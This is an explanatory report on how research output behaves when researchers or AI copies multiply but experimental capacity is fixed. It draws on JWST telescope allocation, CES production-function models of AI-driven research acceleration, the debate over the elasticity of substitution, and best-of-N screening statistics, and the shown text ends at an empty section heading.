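# Research output when researchers are plentiful but experiments are scarce

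## What it means for a field to have many researchers and few experiments

Research needs people to come up with ideas and develop them, and some means of testing those ideas, such as a telescope, a laboratory, a group of patients or a cluster of computers. In many fields, the number of researchers has grown faster than the capacity to test their ideas. Economists have long asked how this affects a field's output. The question has become pressing because artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do a good part of researchers' work.

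The James Webb Space Telescope can provide only a small fraction of the time astronomers request. Astronomers anywhere may propose an observation, and once a year the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which operates the telescope, decides who gets time. For the observing year that began in July 2026, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) reports 2,855 valid proposals from 7,363 investigators. The proposals asked for 99,782 hours, and the institute granted 8,009. For the following year, astronomers requested 138,460 hours and 7,700 are available, according to *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*, a page of STScI notices for observers. That is about 18 hours requested for every hour available, up from about 9 in 2024 (STScI, *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions*, 2024). Supply cannot grow to match demand, because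 a year has only 8,760 hours.

More astronomers, or the same astronomers writing proposals faster, would not add any observing time. Either change might still help astronomers learn more if a longer list of proposals contains better ones and the institute can find them. Additional astronomers might also get more out of each observation. This report examines whether and how much these changes help in astronomy and other fields.

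### The research loop

Research in an experimental field is a cycle in which people propose ideas, choose which to test, run the tests, analyse the results and use them to develop new ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research in nearly the same way, but includes a step for designing experiments, much of which is writing and debugging code and collecting data.

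The loop needs two inputs, research labour and experimental capacity. Research labour is the thinking, coding, analysing and writing done by people or AI systems. Experimental capacity is the number and size of the tests a field can run in a given time, and machines, patients, materials or computing limit it. Proposing, choosing and analysing need mostly labour. Testing needs capacity and some labour. For example, during a large training run, the process that produces an AI model, engineers spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in.

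According to *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, AI agents can already do much of the ideation, planning, experimental design, analysis and writing, but only a real experiment can confirm a hypothesis. "Self-driving" laboratories, where robots repeat experiments and measurements, make testing cheaper, but a person usually still decides whether a proposed experiment is feasible and informative.

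Choosing which experiments to run deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it uses hardly any experimental capacity but determines how that capacity is used. The Webb institute puts a great deal of labour into it. More than 500 astronomers sat on the panels for the 2026 round, and each panel with hours to give out had to carefully rank its best proposals until they added up to twice the hours it expected to have. Panels also looked for programmes so similar that running both would waste telescope time.

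The time and money needed to test an idea vary enormously between fields. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean for almost nothing. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that cheap checking has let programs that generate and score huge numbers of candidates improve on bounds that had stood for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of an answer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical fields may speed up most at first, and that others will follow to the extent that they can make checking cheaper. A field where testing is nearly free can use almost any amount of labour, but in other fields the number of tests researchers can run limits how much labour is useful.

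### Bottlenecks, complements and diminishing returns

A bottleneck is the step that sets the pace of the whole process, so speeding up any other step changes little unless the bottleneck speeds up too. In *Science at the Frontier*, a study of how academics use ChatGPT, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) give this as the reason large gains on some scientific tasks may do little for science overall.

Suppose a field has 50 researchers, each of whom can prepare two tests a year, and machines that can run 100, so labour and capacity match exactly. If a fifty-first researcher can only prepare two more tests, she adds nothing, because there is no machine time left to run them. Labour and capacity are then complements, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other, as with pilots and aircraft. If she can save a test, by spotting in advance that it will fail or by finding the answer in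 old data, labour is to some degree a substitute for capacity. Astronomers routinely use old data, and 231 of the 2,855 Webb proposals were for archival research, which draws on observations the telescope has already made or on theory. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labour can replace capacity, and economists disagree about its value for AI research.

Labour and experimental capacity are rarely pure complements or substitutes, and the relation between them can change as one grows. For example, the first few extra researchers may find many wasteful tests to remove, but by the thousandth there may be none left.

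That is diminishing returns from crowding, where each added researcher contributes less because too many people share the same machines or have the same idea. Returns also diminish over time, because researchers find the easy discoveries first and later ones take more work, even if nobody is short of equipment. More machines relieve crowding but don't replace the easy discoveries already made.

Research productivity is progress divided by the effort spent on it. Progress usually means a growth rate, such as the yearly improvement in a crop's yield or an algorithm's efficiency. This ratio is the standard measure for whole fields, but it has a weakness that matters for this report.

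### Three shortages that look alike

Suppose the invented field grows from 50 researchers to 200, and that one test in ten succeeds at the start. The field can go wrong in three different ways and end up with the same figure.

| What runs short | Researchers | Tests run | Tests that succeed | Successes that someone can check | Checked results per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
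| Tests | 200 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Good ideas | 200 | 400 | 10 | 10 | 0.05 |
| People able to judge | 200 | 400 | 40 | 10 | 0.05 |

Research productivity drops by three quarters in all three cases, but ideas are getting harder to find in only one of them, so the cause can't be determined from the last column alone. The remedies also differ. New machines quadruple output in the field that lacks tests, do almost nothing for the field that lacks ideas, and add to the pile of unchecked results in the field that lacks judges.

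To tell the shortages apart, one has to look at where work piles up. A growing queue of untested ideas suggests a lack of tests, and finished work that nobody has checked suggests a lack of judges. If neither pile exists and results still dwindle, the field more likely lacks ideas. This method is imperfect because a queue can fill up with bad ideas, in which case the field may lack good ideas even though its machines are fully booked.

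*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists across the sciences, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. These answers suggest a shortage of tests. The survey also shows signs of a shortage of judging, since 46 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The answers are self-reported, and heavy users of AI may be over-represented because the researchers recruited through online panels. The survey also doesn't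 measure how many of the untested hypotheses deserve a test.

The Webb telescope is short of observing hours and is, or may soon be, short of reviewers too. Plentiful labour for writing proposals has created more work for the volunteers who review them. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz write that the institute will keep recruiting reviewers. They also warn astronomers not to treat selection as a lottery in which submitting more proposals improves the odds, and ask them to use generative AI carefully. As anecdotal evidence, they report that the lead investigators who submitted the most proposals in that round had none accepted.

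In AI research, Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. Automated researchers could widen this gap simply by producing more experiments, code and decisions per day than people can review.

### Why AI raises the question

Until now, adding researchers has been slow because each one takes a couple of decades to raise and train. Once an AI system can do research, a company can run many copies of it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a rough estimate that the computing used to train a leading AI system is enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and within a few years probably many millions. But the first systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of computation for each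 second of expert thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Forethought expects the computation needed to fall quickly.

AI research is experimental, like medicine, because testing an idea about training means training a model, which takes chips and time. Both are scarce even at the richest companies. According to Fortune (2026), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called the allocation of chips there "pain and suffering", and researchers are also short of chips at Nvidia, which designs most of them. Brockman told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that every team at OpenAI has people whose productivity depends directly on how much computing they have. Smaller institutes have built software that allocates chips much as a committee allocates telescope time. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes one such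 system, which shares out an institute's chips by time budgets and fair shares and decides whose job runs next.

Copies of an AI researcher and the experiments they design both run on chips. A company that wants more research labour may therefore have to take computing away from its experiments, a trade-off that astronomy does not have.

On one view, progress stalls, or at least slows to the pace of the experiments. Once there are enough good ideas to keep the computers busy, more copies of an AI researcher only lengthen the queue of experiments. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others, and training a new generation of models can take months regardless of the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues list limited computing power among the factors that could dampen an acceleration, though they find at least some speed-up plausible.

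On the opposing view, a field with many researchers can work around a shortage of experiments. Better researchers choose better experiments and design smaller ones that answer the same question. They also reduce the computing each experiment needs, since a more efficient training method frees computing for the next test. Forethought relies mostly on this last point, arguing that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and that automated researchers could continue the trend. Its ballpark estimate is that the time AI software takes to double in efficiency might shrink from about six months to one or two.

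In its toy model, such a speed-up depends on whether the number of papers needed to double the efficiency of AI software grows more slowly than the number of AI researchers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress accelerates. But the model assumes that papers require only researchers. Forethought treats the limit on experiments separately, as an obstacle with plausible workarounds, while people who expect a stall would say that this limit determines the outcome.

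So the disagreement is largely about how much good choice and design can replace testing. There are early hints that AI can help with choice. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But that is a much easier task than picking ten ideas out of ten thousand.

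### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody has quite the ideal evidence, which would be a field where the number of researchers grew many times over, experimental capacity stayed fixed, and someone measured the output well. Economic models can show what would follow if researchers could replace experiments with a given ease, but not how easily they actually can. Selection statistics are more specific and give the gain from choosing among more candidates when a field can test only a few, provided one knows how well cheap tests predict expensive ones.

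Long-run data on research effort cover many decades and industries. The problem in the table affects them most, because they usually record the number of researchers and the progress made but little in between. Histories of particular fields, such as particle physics or drug development, are better at showing which shortage held back research, since the queues for machines and patients left records. Their weakness is that a clinical trial is very different from a training run. Natural experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because the number of scientists or their equipment changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the work was.

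AI companies' accounts show how they divide their money between staff and computing, which is some evidence of what each is worth to them at present prices, but weaker evidence of what each would be worth if labour cost a hundredth as much. Direct tests of AI agents can make the relevant comparison on a small scale, by holding the computing budget fixed and varying the researcher. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports a recent test of whether AI systems can invent new training methods, and the early answer was no.

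Reports from inside the companies are the most current evidence and the hardest to interpret. Brockman told Kim that people say they now move two to three times faster, but this describes their labour, and we can't tell from it how much further the research got. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that published cases of AI contributing to AI research are hard to weigh against human effort, and that the reports favour successes. One can also look for acceleration in the models' capabilities, but it becomes visible only once a finished model has the new capabilities. Crediting AI with any of it also requires estimating how much came from human researchers and from larger training runs.

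## Economic models of research with a fixed number of experiments

In economists' models, how far extra researchers can make up for missing experiments depends mostly on one number. The number belongs to a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of each input. Nearly everyone who has argued about AI research has used the same one, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Write L for research labour, E for the number of experiments and Y for the speed of progress. If the two inputs count equally, the function is

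Y = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution is written σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to experiments, a company that minimizes the cost of its research will use about σ percent more labour per experiment. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes the mean, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ.

At σ = 0, the power ρ is minus infinity and the average equals the smaller input. This is the case of fixed proportions, as in the field where a fifty-first researcher adds nothing because the machines are full. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula can't be evaluated directly, but its limit as ρ approaches zero is easy to find. When ρ is tiny, L^ρ is almost exactly 1 + ρ·ln L, so the mean is about 1 plus ρ times the average of the two logarithms. Raising that to the power 1/ρ gives the square root of L × E in the limit, which is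 the Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. Above σ = 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of either can replace the other.

### A worked table

Set labour, experiments and progress all to 1 today. Then hold experiments at 1 and add labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
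| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| σ = 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| σ = 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| σ = 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

Each entry in the Cobb-Douglas row is the square root of the labour multiple. For σ = 0.7, ρ is −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43. With ten times the labour, the labour term is 10^−0.43 = 0.373. The mean of that and 1 (for experiments) is 0.686, and raising 0.686 to the power 1/ρ, or −2.33, gives an output of 2.4. With a hundred times the labour, the labour term is 0.139, the mean is 0.569 and output is 3.7. With a thousand times, the figures are 0.052, 0.526 and 4.5.

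As labour grows, its term approaches zero, but the experiments' term stays at 1, so the mean cannot fall below one half. Output therefore cannot exceed one half raised to −2.33, or 5.0. With equal weights, the general ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 2 at σ = 0.5 and 32 at σ = 0.83.

The rows diverge as labour increases. Ten times the labour multiplies output by 2.4 at σ = 0.7 and by 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. With a thousand times the labour, the figures are 4.5 and 32. Evidence from modest changes in the number of researchers is therefore a poor guide to what happens when AI systems multiply it by thousands.

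The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. If experiments have weight w, the ceiling is w^(−σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.7, this is 2.3 when w = 0.7 and about 17 when w = 0.3. A field can therefore raise its ceiling by finding methods that depend less on experiments, even if σ stays the same.

### Adding time

The table is a snapshot of how one period's labour and experiments combine. This is a serious objection to using it alone to forecast AI research, where the algorithms discovered this year change how much labour and testing the same chips can supply next year. Economists deal with it by putting the CES function inside an equation for growth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it roughly like this:

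speed of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the output of the CES function, now interpreted as effective research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) captures how past progress affects present progress. At φ = 1, constant effort produces a constant percentage improvement each year. Below 1, the percentage shrinks as A grows because ideas get harder to find, as long-run data from many industries suggest. The exponent λ (lambda) sets the penalty for working in parallel, which arises because people duplicate each other's work. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and at λ = 0.5 a company must quadruple its effort to double its speed.

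If an AI system can do everything a human researcher does, the number of copies a company can run is its inference compute (the computing it uses to run trained models) multiplied by A and divided by the computing one copy needs. Once copies far outnumber people, research labour grows in proportion to A. If the stock of physical chips is fixed, the rate at which A increases is then proportional to some power of A. If that power is above 1, A's percentage growth rate rises as A rises, and in the model A becomes infinite in finite time. In reality some physical limit would intervene first, but until then progress would keep accelerating through software improvements alone.

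- When σ is below 1, effort F has a ceiling, so eventually only A^φ is left and the condition is φ > 1.
- When σ is exactly 1, F is E^γ × L^(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on experiments. Labour grows with A, so F^λ contributes A^((1 − γ)λ), and the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1.
- When σ is above 1, labour ends up doing almost all the work, F grows in proportion to A, and the condition is φ + λ > 1.

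If σ is below 1, runaway progress requires φ to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider such a φ fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of humans could have set off runaway progress without any AI.

With φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and equal weights, growth either becomes explosive or fades out, depending on σ. If σ is above 1, the sum is 1.2 and the growth rate rises by about 15 percent each time the algorithms double in quality. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), the sum is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by about 13 percent per doubling. If σ is below 1, the growth rate eventually falls by about a third per doubling.

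These conditions apply to the long run, and a temporary burst is possible even when σ is below 1. Each 1 percent increase in labour adds less to effort as labour grows. At σ = 0.7 and equal weights, it adds 0.5 percent at the start, 0.27 percent after a tenfold increase in labour, 0.12 percent after a hundredfold increase and 0.05 percent after a thousandfold increase. With φ = 0.6 and λ = 0.9, the sum of φ and λ times this percentage starts at 1.05, just enough for acceleration, and drops to 0.84 by the time labour has grown tenfold.

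Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this local version of the condition, which does not require a particular formula. They draw AI progress as a network of causes, multiply the elasticities along each loop that leads from better algorithms back to further improvement, and add up the loops. They represent a shortage of experiments, people or data as a link that weakens over time. Progress accelerates by itself while the total is above 1. In their rough calibration, this requires a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the recent figure at about 9 percent and think it has been rising. The 9 percent comes from engineers' reported speed-ups, so it may overstate the gain if engineers spend the time they save waiting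 for experiments.

### How much the Cobb-Douglas assumption matters

Many forecasts of rapid AI progress set σ to 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times faster. They give labour and experiments equal weight and apply a parallel penalty of 0.6 to the extra copies. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Thinking 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinking does not make researchers interfere with each other's work. The combined factor is 15. With the same labour, the CES formula with σ = 0.7 makes progress only about 4 times faster.

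The 15 was one of several estimates, and Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower median of 8 for the initial speed-up, with a range of 2 to 32. Progress then accelerates further if a ratio they call r, which is λ times labour's weight divided by 1 − φ, is above 1. This is the Cobb-Douglas condition above in another form. Their median for r is 1.2, which they reach by adjusting a value of 1.4 measured for image-recognition software. Improvements in capability and in post-training raise it to 4. The loss of growth in experiment compute then lowers it to 3, a correction for working at a fixed scale of hardware lowers it to 1.7, and an allowance for worsening returns brings it to 1.2. The adjustments for scarce computing are as large as the upward adjustments they offset, and Davidson and Houlden describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They conclude that there is about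 a 60 percent chance that three years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that ten years of progress would.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) leave experiments out of their formula. They average published estimates for three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. A λ above 1 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. If λ is set to 1 and the ratio of the two numbers is kept the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. They warn that computing power was growing rapidly in the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to the extra computing power.

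### The dispute over σ

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues for complementarity by analogy with American manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7. It argues that a similar value in AI research would stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Epoch acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research itself.

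Tom Davidson replied to Epoch in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of σ for various parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies ceilings of about 2 to 100 on the gain from unlimited labour. Davidson regards these estimates as a weak guide to AI. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas AI is forecast to change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of workers who are cleverer or think faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every employee were as good as the best one. Their median answer was about sixfold, which is more than the ceiling of 5 for unlimited labour at σ = 0.7.

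Studies that follow an industry for longer tend to find higher elasticities, and Cobb-Douglas fits long-run growth fairly well. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms short of one input gradually invent methods that need less of it. This takes years or decades in a factory, but Davidson thinks a large population of fast AI researchers could reorganise its own work in days or weeks. That is speculation, but it is a reason to expect σ to be higher in AI research than in a one-year study of manufacturers.

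Davidson's best guess is a σ between 0.83 and 1, which relies heavily on intuition about the ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up today's progress by less than ten times, and somewhat implausible that they could manage less than thirty. He reached this view by asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour, such as designing better experiments, stopping bad runs early and optimising every part of the software. Davidson admits that a sceptic can simply answer that the ceiling is low. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) within a year and without new hardware.

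#### What counts as an experiment

The most important disagreement is about E. If better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson argues, both inputs grow as the algorithms improve, and the bottleneck disappears for any value of σ.

Sceptics reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Whitfill and Wu define the number of such experiments as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor x for how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is good enough, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't increase this number, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the full-size run equally, so only a higher x helps.

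Both positions are special cases of one model. Suppose the number of useful experiments grows as A^e, where e is 0 if every experiment must keep pace with the frontier and 1 if none need to. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually determines effort, so F also grows as A^e, and the condition for runaway progress becomes φ + eλ > 1. With e = 0 this is Whitfill and Wu's nearly impossible condition, and with e = 1 it is the same as for perfect substitutes. So even if labour and experiments are complements, whether progress runs away still depends on e.

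There is little evidence on how much research output can grow when the number of experiments is fixed. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, but algorithms kept improving. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of researchers grew enormously in the same years and labour may have been the scarcer input for much of the time. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note, but methods that work at small scale sometimes fail at large scale. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, from company spending and get opposite answers depending on whether they count compute or near-frontier experiments.

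#### The argument from past growth in compute

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, cites history as evidence against low values of σ. By his estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after 2012, while research labour grew by three or four. If labour and compute were strong complements, such a large change in their ratio should have made one of them nearly worthless at one end of the period.

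Suppose that in the CES formula labour and compute matter equally today and σ is 0.7. Then in 2012, when there was ten thousand times less compute per researcher, 1 percent more labour would have added only about 0.02 percent to progress. Doubling the number of AI researchers would have sped up the field by roughly 1 percent, which hardly anyone believes. Davidson has accepted this argument against a CES function in raw compute, and it moved him further towards high values of σ. The argument is much weaker against a CES function in near-frontier experiments, because their number has barely changed or has fallen slightly.

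Davidson and Houlden credit Greenblatt and Eli Lifland with a thought experiment about an AI company with a thirtieth of the researchers, each thinking thirty times more slowly. If that company would be far behind, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of extra labour to run out at exactly today's staffing level. The formula has this lopsided shape at σ = 0.7, where 900 times less labour makes progress about 200 times slower and 900 times more makes it only 4.5 times faster. But the coincidence is less strange if companies buy researchers and chips sensibly, because they will then end up near the point where neither is much scarcer than the other. High salaries and researchers' complaints about chips suggest that they are near it now.

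### Weak links

Charles Jones and co-authors also find low ceilings, but they derive them from the many separate tasks that make up any piece of work. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economy combines the tasks through a CES function with σ below 1. If the output of every task but one becomes infinite, the infinite terms, raised to a negative power, become zero, and total output equals the output of the one remaining task. The ceiling in the table comes from the same arithmetic, with two inputs instead of hundreds. Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives the example of desktop computers, which have 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s but have not made anyone 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

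Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over both the making of goods and the finding of ideas. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. The delay is long even though automation and new ideas speed each other up. The measurements are rough, because Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks had become automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic. They warn that the figures may change.

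Their model also supports Davidson's point about the long run. The σ between tasks stays fixed, but the elasticity between total labour and total capital differs from it because firms can move a task from people to machines when machines become cheap enough. Most past growth came from such moves. They estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the American private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

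In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) applies the task model to AI research, with human researchers as the scarce input and a baseline σ of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks and its labour is unlimited, humans concentrate on the other half, and research capacity can rise at most about sixfold. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is more than 350-fold. Runaway progress is therefore possible with σ well below 1, as long as the share of tasks that need a human shrinks fast enough. AI labour must also become cheaper fast enough for research capacity to keep up with the rising limit, and Tadepalli finds this condition harder to meet. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations that sample from the range of published estimates, but this figure is not the probability of runaway progress.

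Uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2 percent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result, but that doesn't settle the dispute about experiments, because the model deliberately leaves out experiment compute. If experiments are the bottleneck, the outcome depends on whether the share of research that needs them can shrink in the same way. Davidson thinks it can, because there are several routes to better AI, including better software around existing models and better training data, and a company can move its labour to whichever depends least on large experiments. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, treats the question field by field. In this account, the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are, so the same AI system could transform software design and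 do much less for cancer drugs.

### Limits on working in parallel

All the growth equations above treat λ as constant, so multiplying the number of researchers by ten speeds up progress by the same factor whether a company starts with a hundred of them or a hundred million. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting the next.

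Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, adds another input, the technology for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is software that lets teams of AI agents work together on one project. At any moment, research effort equals the smaller of two numbers, the researchers available and the researchers this technology can put to work at once. If the technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual conditions for runaway progress still apply. If it lags behind the workforce but outpaces the general technological frontier, runaway progress still happens, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

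AI researchers might be good at coordination, which is one part of the problem. Copies of a model start with identical knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. But copies also share the model's biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied group.

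Research is also limited by the order in which experiments have to happen. If each test takes a week and its design depends on the previous result, only 52 can be run in sequence in a year, however many researchers there are. More chips allow more sequences to run in parallel but don't shorten any of them. This limit is separate from a shortage of computing power, and σ doesn't capture it. The longest wait is usually for a new model's training run, though Chan, Winter and colleagues note that companies may be able to avoid some of it by improving an existing model instead.

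Nobody has yet measured how fast the capacity for parallel work improves. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that limit rises.

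## The statistics of choosing among many ideas with few tests

The elasticity σ measures how well labour replaces experiments, but it doesn't explain how this happens. When a field can run only a fixed number of full tests, extra researchers can propose more ideas, screen those ideas with cheap tests, design more informative full tests, and extract more information from each result, as particle physicists have done with collisions they had already recorded. Simple statistics show how much the first two help.

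### The best of N ideas

Suppose researchers have N ideas but can run only one full test. They give every idea a proxy test, which uses fewer resources and is meant to predict the result of the full test. They then run the full test on the idea with the highest proxy score.

This calculation assumes that true quality and proxy scores both follow a normal distribution, and measures them in standard deviations from the average idea. The proxy's predictive validity, v, is the correlation between the two. An idea with a proxy score of 3 has an expected quality of 3v, so the top-scoring of N ideas has an expected quality of v times the expected highest score. The expected highest score is 1.54 for ten ideas, 2.51 for a hundred, 3.24 for a thousand and 3.85 for ten thousand.

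| Predictive validity | 10 ideas | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas | 10,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 | 3.08 |

Going from ten ideas to a thousand roughly doubles the gain, and so does doubling the validity of the proxy. As the pool grows, it takes more additional ideas to match the same improvement in validity. Screening 10,000 ideas at a validity of 0.4 yields a winner no better than screening 23 at 0.8.

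A thousandfold increase in ideas, from ten to ten thousand, multiplies the gain by 2.5. If this gain stands for progress, the CES formula gives the same result when σ is about 0.57. The same increase from a hundred ideas to a hundred thousand multiplies the gain by only 1.75, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.45. The normal distribution has no upper limit, so the gain can keep growing, but doubling its value at ten thousand ideas would take nearly a hundred trillion ideas.

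Adding tests helps much more than adding ideas. At a validity of 0.4, if the field can fully test ten of its thousand ideas instead of one and keep the best, the expected quality rises from 1.30 to about 2.5. Ten times as many ideas with one test would raise it only to 1.54.

The calculation assumes that screening takes no resources and that the thousandth idea comes from the same pool as the first. If half of a thousand ideas repeat the other half, the expected highest score drops only from 3.24 to 3.04. It would drop more if the average quality of ideas fell, or if every idea came from the same few recipes.

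### Validity against volume in drug screening

Scannell and Bosley (*When Quality Beats Quantity*, 2016) used a similar model to ask why drug research became so much more expensive while its tools became so much faster. Each candidate drug has a score on a screening test and a score on the outcome that matters, such as regulatory approval. The two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a given correlation. Candidates above a threshold on the first score go forward, and those above a threshold on the second count as good. Scannell and Bosley calculated what share of the candidates that go forward are good.

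In this model, screening more candidates for each one accepted is equivalent to setting a stricter threshold. A company that accepts only the top thousandth of candidates has to screen a thousand for each one it accepts, so faster screening helps by letting the company be more selective.

For much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the share of good candidates more than screening ten times as many candidates did. In some cases, a change that small could offset a hundredfold change in volume. They suggest that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a 0.1 difference in correlation as noise but regard a tenfold increase in volume as large. Extra volume did almost nothing when the correlation was very low, and it mattered most when the correlation was high and good candidates were very rare.

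The best-of-N formula supports the same conclusion. With a thousand ideas, raising validity from 0.4 to 0.5 helps about as much as having 23 times as many ideas, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 helps only a little more than having four times as many.

Several mediocre tests in a row don't make up for the lack of a good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a single test whose correlation with the outcome is 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Two tests in a row at 0.7 need 33 and three at 0.6 need 70, and selection is still less reliable. Adding a second test can lower the share of good candidates among those selected if it correlates strongly with the first test but weakly with the outcome. Similarly, having another copy of the same AI model review a shortlist may add little, because its judgments will probably resemble the first copy's.

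These are simulations, and Scannell and Bosley got similar but not always identical results with distributions other than the normal. The larger difficulty is that researchers rarely know how valid their field's tests are. Measuring validity would mean putting many candidates, including unpromising ones, through both the proxy and the full test, and full tests are too scarce for that. Volume is easy to count and report to managers, so organisations tend to invest in it.

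### When a few ideas are worth more than all the rest

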